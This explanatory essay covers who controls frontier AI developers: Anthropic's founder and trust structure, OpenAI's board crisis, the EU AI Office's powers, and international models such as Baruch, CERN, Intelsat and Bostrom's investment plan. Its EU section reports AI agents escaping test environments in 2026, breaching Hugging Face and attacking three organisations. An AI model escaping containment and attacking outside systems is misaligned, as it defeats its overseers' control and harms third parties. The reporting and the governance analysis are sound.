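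These companies may have more influence through contracts than through shares. Zinner notes that the contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Under Google's agreement, for example, $10 billion is still available, subject to conditions. There is no sign that any supplier has used such terms to pressure Anthropic, which could resist for a while if one did. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing and raised about $117 billion more. Together, these sums are three and a half times the $70.7 billion it must pay suppliers in the year to September 2027. A developer with less cash would find it harder to resist such pressure.

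### OpenAI's board crisis

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors tested how much a board can do against the wishes of a company's staff and investors. They sat on the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI and had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. On 17 November they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

The directors had the power to dismiss Altman, but the dismissal lasted only a few days. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, which had offered to hire them. Many of them owned valuable shares in a company worth more than $80 billion, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* notes. Venture capital investors also pressed for Altman's return. If the employees had left, the directors would have controlled a company with hardly any staff.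 They agreed to take Altman back, and of the four who had voted against him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

Altman's dismissal from OpenAI is a less direct test of safety against profit than people often assume, because the reasons for it remain contested (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). An independent review found that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, and OpenAI said in its summary of the review that safety concerns had not prompted the decision. The crisis is much better evidence about power, because the directors could choose a chief executive but could not make employees work for one.

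Altman rejoined OpenAI's board in March 2024. Two leaders of the company's safety work resigned that May, and one of them, Jan Leike, said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them. Under OpenAI's agreement with the attorney general of Delaware, the directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security matters. The foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release.

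OpenAI's foundation formally has more power than Anthropic's trust, because it chooses OpenAI's whole board. But it is less independent. When OpenAI reorganised, almost the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company, so most of the foundation's directors were overseeing themselves. The foundation also has money at stake, while Anthropic's trustees do not. If the foundation's committee blocked a model and OpenAI's value fell by 10%, the foundation's $130 billion of shares would lose $13 billion that it could have spent on its charitable work.

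After the crisis at OpenAI, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he said it could not. He was probably right, and is even more likely to be right now. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to reverse the board's decision, whereas Anthropic's staff could join the founders and overrule the trust by voting. That should reassure investors who fear a sudden change of chief executive, but not people who hope the trust would stop the founders in an emergency.

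### How other AI developers divide control

In the other large American AI developers, control rests with one or two founders.

| Company | Who has most control over shareholder votes | Separate body with power over the board |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders, with 50.1% | Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of seven directors |
| OpenAI | Shareholders do not elect the board | OpenAI Foundation, which appoints every director |
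| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk | None |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% | None |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half | None |

Meta's and Alphabet's founders own Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, while ordinary investors in either company get one vote per share or none. Zuckerberg's eighth of Meta therefore carries about 61% of the votes. Page and Brin own about 6% of Alphabet between them. They would need to sell a lot of Class B shares before losing control, but unlike Anthropic's founders, they cannot give away nearly everything and still have control.

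SpaceX's listing in June also concentrated power, but with Musk rather than with a group of seven as at Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Musk's AI company was once a public benefit corporation too, but it gave up that status in 2024, before SpaceX absorbed it.

Google has also faced demands for a separate body to oversee its AI. After it bought the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for a legal structure that would give them more independence. Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting it, according to The Wall Street Journal. Because Google owned DeepMind outright, the laboratory's leaders had little to bargain with beyond their own value as employees.

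The New York Times Company, though outside the technology industry, is a closer precedent for Anthropic. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also compares the two companies' shares. A family trust has elected most of the New York Times Company's directors for decades, and its supporters credit it with protecting the newspaper from investors who wanted higher profits. But the family's wealth depends on the newspaper, whereas Anthropic's trustees have no money at stake.

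### The case for protecting founders and trustees from investors

Anthropic justifies its structure by citing possible harm to people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. Suppose that releasing a new model two months early would earn a company $4 billion, with a one in a thousand chance of an accident that costs the public $20 trillion. The expected cost to the public is $20 billion, five times the company's gain. Shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, so if it is worth $1.2 trillion, their expected loss is at most $1.2 billion, and they would expect to profit from early release. Directors who depend on shareholders for their seats would be under pressure to release early.

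Founders with a permanent majority of votes can refuse other shareholders' demands and turn down a takeover. Without that power, a developer that promised to be careful could end up with a less careful owner. When Anthropic listed, Dario Amodei said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure."

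The share structure makes it possible to keep that promise but doesn't require it. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators even if other companies didn't, but would slow its development of stronger models only if the whole industry did. A founder who doesn't have to please shareholders still has to pay suppliers and keep up with competitors, and may believe that falling behind would make the world less safe.

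### The case against

The structure protects the founders' judgement whether it is good or bad. Investors can press a company to be more careful as well as to earn more. At Meta, shareholders tried for years to raise questions about children's safety at annual meetings. The company resisted them, and Zuckerberg's majority meant that he never had to accept their proposals. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety.

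Investors also worry about their returns. *Misalignment Under the Radar*, a 2024 paper on ways that insiders gain extra votes, cites an earlier analysis in which companies with two classes of shares and a staggered board returned less than the stock market. The comparison cannot show that the share classes caused the difference. Returns are also a poor measure of safety, since a company that delayed a dangerous product might well earn less. But lower returns could make it more expensive for a cautious developer to raise money, and developers that need the most hardware have to raise a great deal.

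A bigger worry is that a mistake or change of mind by only a few people could change how the company is run. Four founders can decide the general vote, and three trustees could replace directors if the trust makes that decision by majority, as it does when it appoints trustees. The seven current founders have worked together for years without a public split, which is reassuring about them but not about whoever remains in 20 years. Anthropic warned investors that the interests of the founders and the trust may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

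Outsiders could do little if these people neglected the company's mission. Delaware law lets shareholders sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against the public good. At a listed company, they need only about $2 million in shares, or roughly 22,500 Anthropic shares at its second-day trading price of $88.91. But judges generally defer to directors who made an informed decision and had no personal interest in it. Someone who owns no shares cannot sue on these grounds, even if an AI system has harmed them.

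The trust has the same weakness. It is a purpose trust, which serves an aim instead of named people, so members of the public cannot sue the trustees as beneficiaries. Its agreement is private, so they also cannot check the trustees' duties or exactly how others could remove the trustees' powers. Anthropic could easily fix the secrecy by publishing the agreement. Allowing outside enforcement would require changing its terms, for example to let an independent body sue trustees who failed to act. At OpenAI, state attorneys general already have some of that power, because a charity controls the company and they supervise charities.

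## How control could be divided among governments and public bodies

State attorneys general can hold OpenAI's foundation to promises the company has already made. Governments could go further and take over some of the decisions that AI developers now make alone: whether to train a new system, who holds the model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model), what rules the system follows, who may use it, and who receives the revenue. A different body could make each decision.

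| Decision | Who could hold it | What that body could block |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to train a system | A national licensing authority, or a treaty body acting for its members | Training runs above a set amount of computing power |
| Who holds the model weights | Several governments, each with one part of an encrypted copy | One country or company running the model alone |
| What rules the system follows | A parliament, or an international board | Training that makes the system loyal to one person or country |
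| Who may use it | Market regulators such as the European Commission | Sales in their territory |
| Who receives the revenue | Tax authorities, public wealth funds or a treaty body | Payouts to private owners that leave out the public |

Of these decisions, who holds the weights matters most, because anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the system, retrain it to follow different rules and sell its services. The bodies in charge of rules, use and revenue therefore depend on the holder of the weights obeying them. Letting the weights spread also cannot be undone the way a bad tax or sales ban can, because nobody can recall a file once people have copied it.

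If several bodies share control, the rules need a default for when they disagree. If a developer needs a licence before it trains a model, a deadlock stops the training, but if it may train until a regulator objects, it can continue during the deadlock and gains from every delay.

### How votes and capture work

A body's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. Suppose three governing bodies hold 45, 45 and 10 votes. Under a simple majority, any two of them can pass a decision and none can pass one alone, so the body with 10 votes has as much power as the others. Under a two-thirds rule, a decision needs 67 votes. The two large bodies can pass one together and either can block it, so the small body's vote never changes the result.

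Dividing a decision also protects against capture, which happens when someone bribes, threatens or replaces the people who run a body and so controls its vote. If one body makes the decision and has a 10% chance of capture, the chance of misuse is 10%. If five such bodies vote, three must agree and the captures are independent, misuse requires at least three captures:

**10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086, or about 0.9%**

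Captured bodies can also block good decisions that the others support, such as fixing a dangerous model. The table shows both risks under different voting rules.

| Approvals needed out of five | Chance that captured bodies can approve something harmful | Chance that captured bodies can block something useful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
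| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The right number of approvals depends on whether wrongly acting or wrongly failing to act would be worse. Nobody can reverse the publication of model weights, so it makes sense to require four or five approvals. An emergency shutdown is easier to reverse, so one or two might be enough, unless hospitals or power grids depend on the system.

This protection disappears if the same event captures all five bodies, because the chance of misuse is then 10% under every rule. A partial link also removes much of the protection. If each body still has a 10% chance of capture but half of that risk comes from one shared cause, the three-of-five rule leaves about a 5% chance of misuse. Five agencies whose heads can be dismissed by one president share such a cause, and so do five governments that take advice from the same developer's AI.

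### Licensing and inspection

A national regulator can require developers to get a licence before they act, or let them act and inspect what they do. The EU's AI Act mostly relies on inspection for general-purpose models, such as Claude and GPT. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that lawmakers designed to escalate. The office can demand documents, then test a model or appoint independent experts to test it, and then require changes. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, these changes can include reducing a serious risk, restricting sales, or withdrawing the model from the market. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide sales in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The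 Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that the powers apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the inspectors ask for as much access as the company's own employees have, including to the model weights and the machines that host the model. They can also make the company switch off logging that would record what they test. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has initial evidence of a violation. Before imposing a fine, it must give the company at least 21 days to reply to its findings.

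The fines are a weaker deterrent than they seem. A fine of 3% of the previous year's sales equals 11 days of that year's revenue, or about one day of current revenue if sales have since grown tenfold. Losing every European customer would cost much more. But the European Commission cannot stop a company from training a model in the United States or selling it outside Europe, so a developer could give up the European market and continue operating elsewhere.

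The first test of these powers concerns AI agents that escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude reached the internet and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for information, including whether the breaches had affected anyone in the EU. The Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that it was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December.

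The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers dispute that it applies, according to Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Commission has little power over a developer that doesn't release its best model.

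The AI Office is small for this work. A report that Christoph cites recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, while Anthropic alone had about 5,300 founders and employees when it listed. The Commission has the advantage of enforcing these rules itself, whereas EU privacy law is enforced by 27 national authorities, and enforcement has been slow and uneven. The Commission can also settle a case by making a company's promises legally binding. When it gained similar powers over large online platforms in 2023, it opened several cases quickly but issued no fines in the first year.

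The United States has no comparable system. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article, argues for licences, independent tests before release and a legal power to halt dangerous work. It points out that American developers have so far only signed a voluntary commitment with no legal force. The federal government can still act, as it did in June when the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models. But it did so without the published tests and procedures that a licensing law would provide, which would limit the government as well as the company.

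A licensing authority acts before a model is built, so it can block more than an inspector can. This also makes its job harder, because it must judge the model in advance, probably by how much computing power the training would use. Rich developers can meet licensing requirements more easily than newcomers, so licences could protect the wealth of the companies they are meant to restrain.

Governments could take a narrower power through golden shares, which let their holder veto certain decisions. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, reports proposals to use them when AI threatens public safety. Such a veto would work even at a company whose founders control most of the votes, but it would not give the government any say over profits.

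### One national project

A government could take all five decisions by putting frontier development into one state-run project, as the United States did with the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants public ownership because he regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. The strongest safety argument for a single project is that, if it were far ahead, it could pause at a dangerous moment without losing its lead, whereas a company with a rival close behind could not. One project would also have only one set of weights to guard.

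The cost is that nobody outside the government could refuse. The Pentagon had to accept Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance, or find another supplier, because Anthropic was a separate company. In a national project, the same chain of command would train the system, write its rules and use it. The research group Forethought thinks the overall effect of centralising Western development is very unclear, but tentatively judges it bad because it would concentrate power, in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*

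Democratic oversight might not make up for this. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project. Harry Truman did not know of it while he was vice president. Unless courts and legislators can see what a national project does, it corresponds to the single body in the capture example, which has a 10% chance of misuse.

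Bostrom also looks at how such a project would share the gains worldwide. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so if they owned the whole project in equal parts, the global Gini coefficient for its ownership would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates the Gini for global share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, so the project would be owned less equally worldwide than shares are. Within the United States, equal ownership by citizens would be far more equal than the present distribution of shares, but Bostrom considers it optimistic to assume that citizens would have equal stakes.

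### A joint laboratory on the CERN model

Several governments could run an AI project together, as they do at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. Members pay according to their national income, but each has one vote on the governing council, so Germany, which provides about a fifth of the budget, has the same vote as Portugal. Most decisions need only a simple majority, though the council tries to reach consensus.

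An AI laboratory with these rules would spread control more widely than any national project, but the country with the most to contribute would be hard to persuade to join. If the United States were one of nine members and paid half the costs, it would still have only one vote, and five small members could outvote it.

CERN's founding convention excludes military work and requires it to publish its results. This openness would also be a problem for an AI laboratory, which would have to keep its model weights secret. Bostrom doubts that this is possible with an international staff, some of them perhaps with diplomatic protection. He also expects the laboratory to be slow to set up, need a great deal of public money and struggle to move as fast as a company.

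The laboratory would not by itself end competition, because companies and countries could go on training their own systems unless a treaty stopped them. Bostrom accepts that great powers might give up their own projects more readily for a joint laboratory than for an American company, but he sees little political will for either at present.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control. Under the plan, presented by Bernard Baruch, a United Nations authority would own or manage the dangerous stages of production, from uranium mines onwards, and inspect every country. The United States would destroy its bombs once the controls were working. Any country that broke the rules would face punishment, which the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto. The plan failed partly because of disagreement over the veto.

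The Soviet Union had no bomb yet and expected the United States and its allies to outvote it in any new body, so the veto was its main protection. Without it, the Soviet Union would have been in a position like that of the body with 10 votes under the two-thirds rule. It proposed banning and destroying atomic weapons first, which would have removed the American advantage before inspections began. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then made no progress in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had its veto, and in 1949 the Soviets tested a bomb.

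The disagreement over which step should come first would return with AI. The leading country would want inspections to work before it shared its model weights, while its rivals would want a share of control before they stopped their own training. Better voting rules might not have saved the earlier plan, because the two governments distrusted each other about much more than voting, but a country that expects to lose every vote has little reason to join.

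### Weighted votes on the Intelsat model

A dominant country agreed to share control of Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global communications satellite network, because that country kept most of the votes. The United States founded Intelsat in 1964 with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Votes depended on expected use of the system, so the United States began with 60.1%, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). New members would dilute that share, but never below 50.5%.

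For 14 kinds of important decision, the Americans needed another 12.5 percentage points of the vote from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. If a deadlock over matters such as budgets or launches lasted 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 points. The United States could then overrule a united Europe, but only if Canada, Australia and Japan all supported it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

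The founders reached agreement within two years of the American law that began the process. They kept the group small and left the hardest questions for a later agreement, which took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%. The United States had accepted this in advance in exchange for a fast start.

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, adapts the design to AGI in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which he presents as work in progress. The nine founding members would be the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build the system and agree not to train frontier models outside the project. Other countries could buy in. Countries that stayed out but stopped training frontier models would get a small stake and restricted access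 to the AI, and countries that did neither would lose all AI-related trade.

| Group | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Not specified |
| Later buyers, including companies and individuals | 23% | Countries only |

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or changing the rules it follows, would need two-thirds. This would protect the allies far more if it means two-thirds of all equity, because the United States would then need 14.7 more percentage points. Until other countries buy in, nearly all of these would have to come from the eight other founders. If each held about 1.9%, any one of them could block a major decision.

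But companies and individuals would have no votes. If they bought the whole 23%, the 10% for countries in good standing also carried no votes, and major decisions needed two-thirds of the votes that existed, the United States would have 52 of 67 votes, or 78%. It could then pass major decisions alone. In his summary, MacAskill prevents this by also requiring agreement from two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, but he leaves that requirement out of his draft treaty.

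The plan backs up votes with technical controls, in case the United States tries to take over the project. Half the computing power would be outside the United States. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could use the parts unless six founders agreed. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to switches that shut down the data centres.

How those switches work matters as much as the voting rules. If each of nine founders could shut everything down alone and had an independent 10% chance of capture, there would be a 61% chance that at least one captured government could do so. Bostrom describes a way to make a shutdown require several countries. Each country holds a cryptographic key and regularly sends a signed message, and the data centres keep running as long as enough messages arrive. If nine countries held keys and the centres needed four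 messages, any six countries could stop them by staying silent, but five could not.

MacAskill's plan would also share some revenue with countries that have no part in building AI. Countries in good standing would receive 10% of the equity, half divided equally among them and half according to population. India, with about 18% of the world's people, would receive around 0.9% of the project. An American's share would still be more than 200 times an Indian's, although the United States would have to pay for its stake and India would get this part free.

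Whether the United States would join is uncertain. It depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites in 1964, when it could have built them itself. The most advanced chip factories need machines made in the Netherlands, and the Dutch government could threaten to withhold them. In return for sharing control, the United States would get secure supplies, help with the costs and a legal monopoly that it would mostly run. But Forethought points out that in the 1960s both sides expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, which made the promise to renegotiate believable. AI that improves itself could widen the American lead, and the United States might then refuse to give up votes in a renegotiation. MacAskill would allow members up to five years after AGI to agree a permanent treaty.

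### Open Global Investment

Bostrom would leave development with private companies and let investors around the world buy shares in them. Foreign governments could buy shares too, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The host government, most likely the United States, would set safety rules and could forbid a release. It would also promise not to seize the company or single it out for punitive taxes. Placing data centres in several countries would make that promise harder to break. The model could work with one company or several.

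Bostrom's reasoning is mainly about incentives. If politicians, pension funds and rich families in many countries owned shares in the company, they would have a reason to defend it against seizure. A rival government that owned part of the leading developer might feel slightly less need to race against it, though Bostrom does not expect this to stop rivals from building their own AI. Property law also already exists and courts know how to apply it, so nobody would have to invent an institution in a hurry.

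Wide ownership would not guarantee wide control, because his model allows some shares to carry more votes than others. His example has ordinary shares with one vote each, a second class with 10 and a third with 1,000, and he suggests reserving the more powerful shares for citizens of countries that accept a common safety framework. If 90% of the shares were ordinary, 9% had 10 votes each and 1% had 1,000 each, that 1% would carry about 85% of the votes.

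| Class | Share of profits | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote each | 90% | 8% |
| 10 votes each | 9% | 8% |
| 1,000 votes each | 1% | 85% |

In June 2025, Bostrom described the existing system as a rough approximation of his model. SpaceX and Anthropic have since gone public, which brings the system closer to the model in ownership but not much closer in control, because founders kept a majority of the votes at both companies.

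Influence under the model also depends on wealth, so people in poor countries would have very little. Bostrom accepts this but thinks they would have even less under an American national project or a privately held company. He suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people who cannot afford them. A public wealth fund could do the same for its citizens. Without such purchases, the gains from AI shared through the model would go mostly to today's shareholders, and the poorer half of the world would depend on taxes for a share.

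The promise to investors could make it harder to impose those taxes, especially the progressive capital tax that Trammell and Patel want. Bostrom wants governments to pledge not to impose confiscatory taxes on the company, ideally in laws and treaties. An ordinary profit tax would still be allowed. But a tax high enough to slow the growth of the largest fortunes might look confiscatory to the people paying it, and a treaty would give foreign investors grounds to challenge it.

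There is also reason to doubt that an American government would keep its side of the bargain. In November 2026 President Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Such a ban would rule out the dispersed data centres in both Bostrom's and MacAskill's plans.

### Speed and rivalry between states

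Any of these bodies could be too slow. Bostrom expects that if AI improved very quickly, written rules would fall behind and the people in charge would have to rely on their own judgement. He proposes that officials meet regularly with the company or work inside it. This would speed up decisions, but a company can more easily capture officials who depend on it for information.

Intelsat's 60-day rule offers another way out of a deadlock by lowering the number of votes required as time passes. But in early December 2026 the best open-weight model was, by one estimate, 93 days behind the leading closed ones, so a 60-day deadlock could use up about two-thirds of a lead of that size. A project's members could wait safely only if they were much further ahead or if their rivals stopped too.

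China, the main rival, would have no founding role in MacAskill's plan. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its importance to chipmaking, to improve the chance that China joins later. If it joined, China would be a minority member of a project where the United States held most of the votes, much as the Soviet Union would have been under the Baruch Plan. Intelsat had the same problem, and the Soviet Union set up a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik stayed small, but China is much closer to the United States in AI than the Soviet Union was in communications satellites.

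The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Trump also announced "joint guardrails". He did not say what they would cover or when they would apply, and the United States had tightened its restrictions on chip sales to China only days earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

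An agreement between two governments avoids the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan, because neither can outvote the other. Each would have a veto, like the two large bodies under the two-thirds rule, and other countries would have no say. The agreement would also need a way to check that both sides complied. Inspectors could count chips and visit data centres, but each government would have to let them in, and neither has offered to do so yet.
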